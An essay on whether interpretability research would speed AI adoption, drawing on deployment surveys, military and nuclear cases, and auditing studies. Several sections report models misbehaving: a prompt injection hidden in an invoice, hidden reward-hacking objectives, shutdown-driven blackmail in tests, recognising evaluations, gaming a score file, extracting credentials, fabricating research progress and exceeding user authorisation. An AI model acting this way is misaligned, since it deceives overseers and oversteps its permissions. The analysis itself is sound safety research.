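In 2026, 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given any agent broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

This is the best support in the surveys for the view that AI has spread only where little can go wrong, but it does not establish that opacity is the reason. For example, a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice to trick an agent that pays suppliers into paying him. The bank might be liable for the loss, and nobody could recall the money. Even if the bank understood exactly how the trick worked, it could still refuse to let the agent pay anyone. It would need an agent that resists such attacks, a spending limit or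 a person who approves each payment. Spending limits and human approval are available now.

### Military use

The Action Plan promised benefits mainly in national security, so military records are the most direct test. They show large purchases and fast uptake before any result from AI Forge. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes for national security work. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a chat platform for the whole department, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. By early 2026, more than a million of the about three million people with access had used the platform.

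That is fast for any government software. But a user count includes people who logged in once, and the platform is for unclassified work, such as drafting documents and summarising research. Even a million users would not show that AI is used in any decision that puts lives at stake.

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 is more revealing because it describes what leaders thought was slowing adoption. It treats the department's own procedures as the bottleneck and seeks to shorten them. It tells officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, which is too little time for anyone to study a frontier model's internals in depth. The strategy also sets up a board to remove internal obstacles to data access, testing and certification, and it argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

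The public statements about the contracts, the platform and the strategy do not seem to make approval depend on interpretability. Approvals for classified systems might depend on it, but their files are secret. As a more general safeguard, officials during the Biden administration turned the department's ethical principles for AI into detailed interactive checklists for people who run AI programmes. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* notes that this work survived the change of president and that the Plan recommends refining it. Officials can complete a checklist about testing, responsibility and human oversight without identifying the model's internal features.

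The department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about terms of use. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks, so their opacity had not prevented deployment. The department wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The president responded in late February by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

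The seller did raise reliability as a concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If interpretability could show that a model was reliable enough, a cautious supplier might relax its restriction on such weapons, and military use would grow. This would be an unusual form of the adoption rationale, because the company selling the model would be the one that needs convincing. The restriction on mass surveillance would remain, since the objection to it does not depend on whether the model makes mistakes.

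The administration has restricted a frontier model for a technical reason at least once. In June 2026, according to the Wilson Center, it temporarily limited foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways to jailbreak it, or trick it past its developer's controls. The jailbreaks were a failure of adversarial robustness, one of the Action Plan's three research subjects. This suggests that AI Forge's interpretability funding may not be the part of its budget most likely to affect deployment decisions.

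### A nuclear plant and a cockpit

Electricity companies and airlines are slower to change than most businesses, and their regulators can block changes. Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power plant, began introducing a generative AI tool in late 2024. The tool does not control the reactor, but searches the plant's many technical documents so that staff can find procedures and maintenance records faster.

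Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 50.59, a nuclear plant's operator can make many changes without the Commission's prior approval. The operator must check, among other things, that a change would not increase the likelihood of an accident or a safety equipment failure more than minimally. A search tool that doesn't affect safety equipment should pass easily, even if it is opaque. Software that moved the control rods would almost certainly need approval. For digital safety equipment, the Commission looks at how the operator developed and tested the software, and whether an independent backup would still protect the plant if the software failed.

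The rule therefore lets operators quickly adopt an opaque tool in a nuclear plant but keeps it away from the reactor. This fits the idea that AI has spread only to safe tasks. But the rule is based on consequences and backups, so an operator that could explain every feature in its language model would still have to show what happens when the model is wrong.

The aviation system has a more direct role in operations. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers had a computer work out this advice rather than writing it by hand. They described how aircraft move and set a penalty for collisions and a smaller one for needless alarms. The computer then calculated the best advice for every combination of height, speed and distance, producing an enormous table of numbers.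 In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

Engineers can inspect any entry in the table, but nobody can read the whole table and understand it as they would a page of rules. The case for approving the new system rested heavily on its performance. Its developers ran it through millions of simulated encounters, based on radar records of real traffic, and compared its collision risk and unnecessary alerts with those of the existing system. They also tested it in flight. The industry standard for the new system came out in 2018, and the FAA has since accepted that standard as a basis for approving equipment.

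ACAS X is an imperfect precedent for a neural network, because its designers know exactly what the computer was optimising and the table never changes in flight. Certifiers normally expect a manufacturer to trace each piece of airborne software back to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a single weight in a network. European aviation guidance on machine learning is meant to fill this gap with evidence about the training process, and explainability is one of its objectives. Interpretability might therefore help with approval in aviation, probably more than in banking. But the research would have to suit small networks with narrow tasks, and AI Forge is aimed at frontier models.

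### Two readings of fast uptake

A sceptic can conclude from this evidence that opacity is not the main barrier to adoption. Nearly every bank in one survey uses AI in credit and risk decisions, most of their leaders would accept a black box that performed better, and the Pentagon gave its whole workforce access to chatbots that their developers still could not explain. A defender of the adoption rationale can answer that the argument concerns higher-stakes uses than drafting memos. Organisations still keep a person in charge where a mistake could kill someone or move money irreversibly, and they may continue to do so until someone can explain how the AI works.

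The sceptic is right about most of the AI now in use. Businesses that hold back mostly do so for reasons other than a lack of interpretability, so an advocate should not cite slow adoption in general as a reason to fund interpretability. The defender is right that organisations limit AI's autonomy in high-stakes uses, but the evidence that they do so because they don't understand the systems is much weaker. The records rarely show whether organisations would relax those limits for a system they understood. Concerns about errors, security, liability and the newness of the technology would lead to the same limits.

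Records of rejected proposals would be the best evidence for deciding between the two readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group considers 100 high-stakes AI systems and rejects 60. It turns down 25 for errors in testing, 15 over liability, 12 over patient data and 8 because nobody could explain the outputs. Perfect explanations could get those 8 approved and might help engineers fix some of the 25 that made errors, so interpretability could add at most 33 approvals. If the group had instead rejected 40 of the 60 because nobody could explain the outputs, the defender would be right and the case for funding would be far stronger.

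Even good records would miss systems that nobody proposed because everyone expected a refusal. A second comparison could reveal some of these. If opacity holds back high-stakes AI, readable models should be approved faster than opaque ones of equal accuracy for the same job. If approval takes equally long for both, the delay has another cause. Researchers would need the date of each application and decision, the type of model, the stakes and the evidence the approving official relied on.

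The government could collect much of this cheaply. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (April 2026) examined how agencies buy AI. An unofficial summary, k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast*, describes 13 purchases in the report, including facial recognition for airport security and software that detects seizures in veterans. The summary lists six recurring difficulties: access to experts, rights over data and intellectual property, purchasing timetables that do not fit AI development, defining requirements, testing and continuous evaluation, and unclear prices. It does not list explainability by name, though explainability could come up under testing.

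GAO found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, and all four agreed to start sending them to a shared repository. If agencies also had to report on the form whether officials had wanted an explanation of the model, got one and changed their decision because of it, the repository could begin to provide evidence on the question within a year or two.

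## When evidence from a model's internals counts against deploying it

An official who gets a good explanation of a model may decide not to use it. If the model has hidden faults, an interpretability tool that works will reveal them, whereas the adoption rationale mostly assumes that better understanding will be reassuring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several unwelcome findings about the internals of its own systems, though none seems to have stopped a release.

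### What auditors can find

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing exercise in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the automated scorers used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. But the successful teams also questioned the model and searched its training data, so the exercise does not show how much the internals contributed.

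In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured that contribution more directly. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied opening passages for the audited model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without any access to internals.

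Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but often made results worse on harder ones. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results or drew the wrong conclusion from it. An official reading an interpretability report could make the same mistakes.

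All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates do not show how often a tool would raise a false alarm. Anyone deciding whether to approve a system needs both rates.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported that sparse autoencoders also did worse than linear probes, a simpler method that takes little compute, at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The team said it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also match them at identifying spurious correlations, the kind of fault that the pneumonia network probably had. Neither result rules out other uses for sparse autoencoders.

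Access to internals seems to help most when a model's own account of its decisions is missing or false. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models to decide by following small decision trees based on ten facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, no method that used internals beat prompting alone. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, some methods helped, particularly those that measure how sensitive a decision is to each input, but most others added little.

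The type of fault matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for clinical tasks and asked an AI auditor to find them. All three of the internal methods they tried helped to reveal racial bias. With age bias, steering lowered the auditor's recovery score by 0.21. A hospital could not assume that a tool with a good record on one bias would find another. (The researchers used a fairly small auditing model to save money, and a stronger one might do better.)

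### A list of unspoken words

The Jacobian lens is probably the strongest new tool of 2026. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described it in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a model's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

Take the activations *h* at one layer while the model reads a text. A small change in *h* affects the activations in the final layer, and through them the words the model will produce now or later. The researchers measured this effect at many positions in 1,000 texts and took the average:

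*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

To read a new set of activations, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring ones form the list. Averaging over many texts separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from the way one text uses it.

In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. Before the model begins its reply, the list includes "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is a standard 1,000 mg, the list includes "safe" and "safely".

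Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model from the 2025 auditing exercise. The words "reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the top 25 at the start of its answers, even when the question was simple arithmetic. They never appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew the objective and were counting two words that fitted it. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to pick them out of a list made up largely of words like "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method does at least work outside the company.

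### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough to show a model is safe. The lens can identify only concepts that fit a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense. Training may also make a bad behaviour so automatic that it bypasses the activations the lens can read.

These limits matter less when the lens finds something. If it shows "fraud" while a model is filling in a form, an investigator can check the form. If it shows nothing, the model may be honest or the lens may have missed the problem. Current methods are therefore better at flagging possible problems than at showing that a model has none, which is what approval depends on.

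Some of the people who want more interpretability research expect it to get much better. In a 2025 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also made the adoption case, arguing that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the assumption that researchers can understand a very complex system by taking it apart into small mechanisms. They cited Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as part of their evidence.

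Nanda, who leads that Google DeepMind team, is a different kind of critic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he wrote in a personal capacity that he did not expect any current line of research, including behavioural testing, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still thought interpretability was worth funding, because developers could combine evidence from internals with other safeguards to make a system more robust than either would alone. By December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) was describing his team's move away from complete understanding and towards methods it could test on existing models.

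An assurance case can use an internal test that is too unreliable to certify a model by itself, provided that it catches faults the other tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 per cent of faults. If an internal test catches half of the rest, the share that escapes falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If it catches only faults that the behavioural tests also catch, the share stays at 20 per cent, however well the internal test performs on its own. *AuditBench* suggests that internal tools often add little to good prompting. They should add most when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, since more prompting of the same kind would produce more good behaviour.

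### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025, could recognise when it was being tested. Features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. They became active when the model read emails that testers had written to tempt it into blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognising the tests.

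To test for a causal effect, Anthropic used steering to suppress the features associated with recognising tests. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, however, the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors under every such intervention, and usually better. The features also explained only a small part of the variation in misbehaviour between runs. Anthropic added that recognising a test need not involve strategic deception, since it might remind the model of its ethical principles.

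The finding did not change Anthropic's decision to release the model, which the company described as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems so far. But it led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests and to recommend that white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, become a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

About nine months later, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a clearer result with the Jacobian lens. In their scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. The researchers removed 28 directions for words of this kind from the model's activations and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

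| | Normal model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs with attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in the altered runs would have been about 1 in 10,000. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence because there were only six versions of the scenario. In the other 167 altered runs, the model did not attempt blackmail, and its reasoning usually appealed to ethics. The experiment shows that recognising the test was one reason for the perfect score, and that the score made the model look somewhat safer than it was. It does not measure how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use, when no part of it has been removed.

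Anthropic withheld the full results of a similar set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which it released soon after. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised tests without saying so. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. That is a good reason not to advertise them, but Anthropic still released the model, and buyers had less evidence about it.

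### Warnings inside Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to look for problems during training as well as before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, it chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's activation reached the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Another Claude model discarded uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

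In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its computer for files on how its work would be scored. It found them. In another case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. A feature for security risks and data leaks was active when the model eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

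Anthropic tested some of these features by steering. Surprisingly, moderately increasing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" often made the model stop and refuse instead of searching harder for credentials. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer considered that approach and tried ordinary ones. In some other scenarios, a moderate increase produced more misbehaviour, while higher strengths mostly produced refusals.

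Steering the model along emotion-related directions towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. An alarming name is therefore a poor reason to switch off a feature, and an engineer who switched off everything that looked like guilt or fear might make the model more dangerous.

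Anthropic reports that it sometimes mitigated training problems that the monitoring had exposed. It never trained the model directly on the feature readings, since a model trained that way might learn to suppress a warning feature without changing the behaviour. Anthropic also believes that the overly aggressive actions became much rarer and less severe in the final version. It does not say how much of that improvement came from interpretability, but this is better evidence that understanding a problem helps developers fix it than most laboratory experiments provide.

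Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only a limited release. Jack Lindsey, one of its researchers, wrote that the company had investigated the model's internals before the release and found sophisticated, often unspoken strategic thinking, TechRadar reported. There seems to be no public evidence that these findings were the reason for the limited release. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, adds that internal analysis found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

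Anthropic reported similar findings in June 2026. Its system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that the model's internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected behaviour so far. The company called the trend worth watching closely. Again, neither finding seems to have delayed a release.

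### What the internals add to the transcript

In many of these cases, the misconduct was already visible in the transcript. The credential transcript shows the model searching where it should not, and the internals mainly helped to show whether it did so knowingly or by mistake. The same is true of several cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, to which Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens. In one, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the file containing the score. The lens listed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures.

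The difference between a blunder and a knowing breach can matter to an official, because a blunder may call for clearer instructions, while a knowing breach suggests that the model will ignore clear instructions too. But the official could have rejected the system based on the edited file alone.

Internal evidence can also make a model look better. During an audit of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had judged broadly well aligned, the model searched for news about interpretability research. An auditor fed it invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and made up research progress instead. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, so it had probably recognized them as an attempt to trick it. That excuses the omission, which otherwise looks like a cover-up of bad news about Anthropic,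 but it doesn't excuse the made-up progress.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI went further than any of these examples and abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

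These all describe behaviour. Without reading any activations, a tester can compare a model's report with a log of its actions, or check whether it used a tool without permission. Press accounts of the decision do not mention evidence from internals. OpenAI may have had some, but the reasons it gave would have been enough on their own.

Interpretability could be more useful for OpenAI's next step, which is to investigate what caused the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. If the two depend on the same internal mechanism, engineers may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. If not, more training might fix the fault without making the model give up early again.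 Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further. The bad result may therefore only have delayed adoption.

### What a test is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a test for hidden faults should increase the use of AI and when it should reduce it. Suppose 10 per cent of systems have a hidden fault. A test catches 80 per cent of the faulty systems but also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. Deploying a sound system brings a benefit of 10, and not deploying a system brings none.

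Of every 100 systems, 90 are sound, and 81 of those pass the test. The other 10 are faulty, and 2 of those pass. The table shows the average value per system for two possible losses from a fault.

| | A fault costs 200 | A fault costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everything untested | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Deploy only after a pass | 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 4.1 | 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 7.1 |
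| Test, then ignore the flags | −11 | 4 |

If a fault costs 200, a sensible buyer without a test deploys nothing. With the test, she deploys the 83 systems out of 100 that pass and gains 4.1 on average. The test makes deployment worthwhile, as the adoption rationale predicts, even though it misses a fifth of the faults. This is also the best answer to the complaint that interpretability cannot certify safety. A pass doesn't guarantee that a system is safe, but it cuts the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent (2 in 83), which is enough to change the buyer's decision.

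If a fault costs 50, the buyer would deploy all 100 systems without the test. The test raises the average value from 4 to 7.1, and the whole increase comes from stopping 17 of them. Stopping eight faulty systems saves 4 on average (0.08 × 50), and stopping nine sound ones loses 0.9 (0.09 × 10), for a net gain of 3.1. The fall in adoption from 100 to 83 per cent is therefore an improvement.

With these error rates, deploying everything untested breaks even when a fault costs 90 (9 − 0.1 × 90 = 0). Between about 11 and 90, the test is valuable because it stops some systems from being deployed. Between 90 and 405, it is valuable because it makes deploying the systems that pass worthwhile. Above 405, even systems that pass are not worth deploying, since 8.1 − 0.02 × 405 = 0. Below about 11, the buyer would do better to ignore the test, because blocking sound systems would lose more than stopping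 faulty ones would save.

The survey and deployment evidence suggests that many organisations are in the middle range, because they already use AI they do not fully understand. Better tests would then reduce that use, at least at first. The Action Plan's high-stakes military uses are more likely to be in the range where a test makes use possible.

If the buyer ignores the flags, as in the bottom row of the table, the test adds nothing. It can even do harm if its existence persuades her to deploy systems she would otherwise have rejected. When a fault costs 200, her payoff then falls from 0 to −11.

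If engineers could clear or fix every flagged system at a cost of 4 each, the 17 flagged systems would add 0.17 × (10 − 4), or about 1, to the average value, and every system would eventually enter use. The adoption rationale is strongest in this case, but it requires methods that fix faults as well as find them. The Mythos Preview experiments suggest that such repairs can be unpredictable.

No one has measured error rates like these for interpretability tools on real frontier models. Auditing experiments come closest, but they use planted faults, and real faults may be easier or harder to find. Until someone measures the error rates, a buyer cannot tell how much to trust a pass.

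### Who sees a bad result and who can act

The developer is usually the first to see evidence from a frontier model's internals, and may be the only one. Many of these models are proprietary, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to analyse the systems that motivate much of the research. Using interpretability methods also takes specialist knowledge, so buyers mostly depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing findings that competitors and journalists could use against it.

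Evidence from internals may also fail to persuade people who do see it. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without showing deceptive behaviour. A list containing "fraud" is easy to dismiss if the transcript looks innocent. The blackmail experiment was more persuasive because the researchers changed the activations and produced output anyone could read.

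The developer also decides whether to release the model, and it loses money by waiting. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that the financial incentive to release does not always prevail. The news came on the eve of its developer conference and on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model. But OpenAI was already under pressure over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and a company without that history might have judged the same results more leniently.

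Outsiders have fewer options than the developer. A buyer can refuse a system if it hears about the problem. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, which would give an outside party a say in deployment. A government research sponsor may also learn of a fault, but AI Forge's published rules do not require anyone to act on it.

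A sponsor that wants adoption also has a reason to prefer lenient tests. Suppose the alternative to the test above catches only 20 per cent of faults but flags just 1 per cent of sound systems. If a faulty system in use has a value of −50, the lenient test lets 97 per cent of systems through and yields an average value of 4.9 (0.891 × 10 − 0.08 × 50). The stricter test lets 83 per cent through and yields 7.1. A programme manager whose success depends on the number of systems in use would choose the lenient test, even though it is worse for the people using them. This can happen without anyone suppressing a result, if the sponsor funds the projects that seem most likely to produce favourable ones.

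Other incentives encourage exaggeration. An interpretability team gets more attention for finding "strategic manipulation" than for finding nothing, and a competitor or campaigner may repeat the finding without its caveats. In the calculation, only 8 of the 17 flagged systems had a fault, so a flag should prompt a further test, such as steering or a realistic trial, before anyone treats it as conclusive.

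A sponsor could reduce both problems by specifying, before the research begins, which result would pause a deployment, which officials must receive the finding, and how quickly they must reply. It could also count a well-founded decision not to deploy as a success, just as it would count a system that enters use. These terms would cost very little compared with the research, and a sponsor that refused them would be showing applicants which results it hoped to see.

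## Why governments might pay for interpretability that developers also fund

If hospitals and armed forces hold back from using language models because nobody can explain how they work, the companies selling the models lose customers and have good reason to pay for interpretability research themselves. This complicates the case for government funding, because the more interpretability increases sales, the less public money it should need.

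DARPA says private industry neglects the problems in AI Forge because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". Marge wrote on a slide in August 2026 that the "market will not solve this organically". But DARPA also expects the research to speed adoption by industry, which seems like a commercial payoff.

The word "immediate" partly reconciles the two claims, because DARPA hopes to make these research directions less risky so that frontier companies will invest in them later. Beyond that, both claims can be true only if a method is worth a lot to an industry but worth less to any single company than it would cost that company. This can happen when rivals share the benefit, when customers cannot check what a developer tells them, or when the only buyers are a small, specialised market.

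### Two developers and one method

In a hypothetical case, a method for finding hidden faults costs 10 to develop and is worth 7 to each of two developers. A developer that paid for it alone would lose 3, so neither would fund it alone. Yet the method would be worth 14 to the two together, 4 more than it costs.

The 7 that a rival gains without paying is a spillover. Once someone publishes the method, both developers can use it without interfering with each other, and neither can exclude the other. Economists call anything with these two properties a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it.

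Now suppose the method is worth 12 to one developer, perhaps because the developer sells mainly to hospitals. That company would spend 10 to gain 12 without government help. If the government pays first, the company keeps its money and the public gets a method that would have existed anyway. This is called crowding out, in which public money replaces private money instead of adding to it.

| Worth to developer A | Worth to developer B | Without a grant | With a grant of 10 |
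|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Nobody develops the method | A method worth 14 |
| 12 | 7 | A pays for it | The same method, and A saves 10 |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody develops the method | A method worth 6, which is a loss unless other people gain at least 4 |

Companies may neglect an interpretability method because they cannot capture its benefits, or because it does not work very well. An official who hears only that industry neglects the method cannot tell which reason applies.

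In the top row, the two developers could also split the cost, each paying 5 and gaining 2. That might be easy to arrange with only two companies, but each would do better if the other paid for everything, and the temptation to wait grows as more companies stand to benefit. A government could help by organising the split. IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* summarises a proposal for a research consortium that would bring government and AI companies together.

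A grant need not cover the whole cost. If a method costs 10 to develop and is worth 7 to the developer, a grant of slightly more than 3 would persuade the developer to go ahead, and the government could require it to publish the result. But only the developer knows what the method is worth to it. A developer that values the method at 12 can claim to value it at 7 and collect the grant for work it was going to do anyway.

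The argument also changes if the second developer is foreign. A government that counts only domestic benefits would pay 10 for something worth 7. It might still want foreign AI systems to be safer, since their failures can cross borders, but a government trying to keep a national lead has less reason to fund methods that everyone can use. AI Forge has this problem in a mild form, because it seeks an American advantage through openly licensed code.

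### Buyers who cannot check, and buyers who are few

Suppose a hospital would pay an extra 12 for a triage model whose developer had searched it thoroughly for shortcuts like the asthma error. Two companies say they have done this, but only one has. If the hospital cannot tell them apart, it will probably pay neither the full 12, and the careful company may not recover its costs.

A credible test is missing here. If an independent laboratory could check the claim, the careful company could charge for its work and would not need a grant. Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an innovation think tank, told Congress in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023) that AI companies tend to publicise benchmarks that make their own models look good. He also argued that companies naturally spend less on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on finding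 commercial applications, and he suggested a public effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

An intelligence agency might run a model on an isolated network and need to trace failures without sending any records to the developer. If only a few dozen customers need this, the developer may prefer to work on something that millions of subscribers want. Government funding would then be more like buying equipment than supporting a public good.

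The Federation of American Scientists lists several ways to pay in such cases, including advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. The government pays nothing for failed attempts, and developers have to judge whether the method is feasible. But a tool built for isolated military networks may be of little use to a bank, so this reason for funding is a weak basis for expecting industry to adopt AI faster.

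### What companies and investors already pay for

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability researchers, but none of the three seems to publish how much it spends on them. This makes it hard to detect whether government funding is crowding out the companies' own spending. If Anthropic cut its team's budget by $5 million after AI Forge began, nobody outside the company would know.

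Anthropic's history counts somewhat against DARPA's claim about neglected research. The company funded early work on mechanistic interpretability that Dario Amodei said, at the Council on Foreign Relations, had no commercial value for its first four years, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. But Anthropic's founders cared unusually strongly about safety, so this is not good evidence that a typical software company would do the same.

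By April 2025, Amodei expected interpretability work to bring commercial returns. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to use it to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations of decisions, and he told competitors who disliked that idea to invest more themselves. This plan relies on the adoption rationale, and if he is right, Anthropic belongs in the second row of the table.

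Amodei wanted governments to encourage interpretability, mainly through disclosure rules and export controls rather than grants. He proposed light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving responsibly. He opposed making companies examine their models' internals, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. He also supported export controls on chips, to give democracies a lead that they could partly use to get interpretability right.

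Disclosure would address both spillovers and unverifiable claims at little public expense. But a company that must publish its methods has slightly less reason to invent them, and a description of a test does not prove that anyone carried it out well.

Investors also expect to make money from interpretability. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The $150 million would pay for 100 AI Forge projects at the first-cycle cap, excluding computing costs, but it has to cover all the company's work, not just research.

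Goodfire sells a platform for understanding, changing and monitoring models, and its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. It also uses interpretability for scientific research, and with the company Prima Mente it examined a biological model and reported finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A government grant to a similar company for either kind of work would carry a high risk of crowding out private funding.

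Private companies produce public goods too. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that single neurons make more sense than researchers had thought. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated, but it also responds to other pointed objects. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such results can guarantee a complete picture, and nobody yet knows whether the approach works on frontier models. Still, the essay did not need government funding, and Goodfire's rivals can use the idea without paying.

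### Philanthropy and mixed funds

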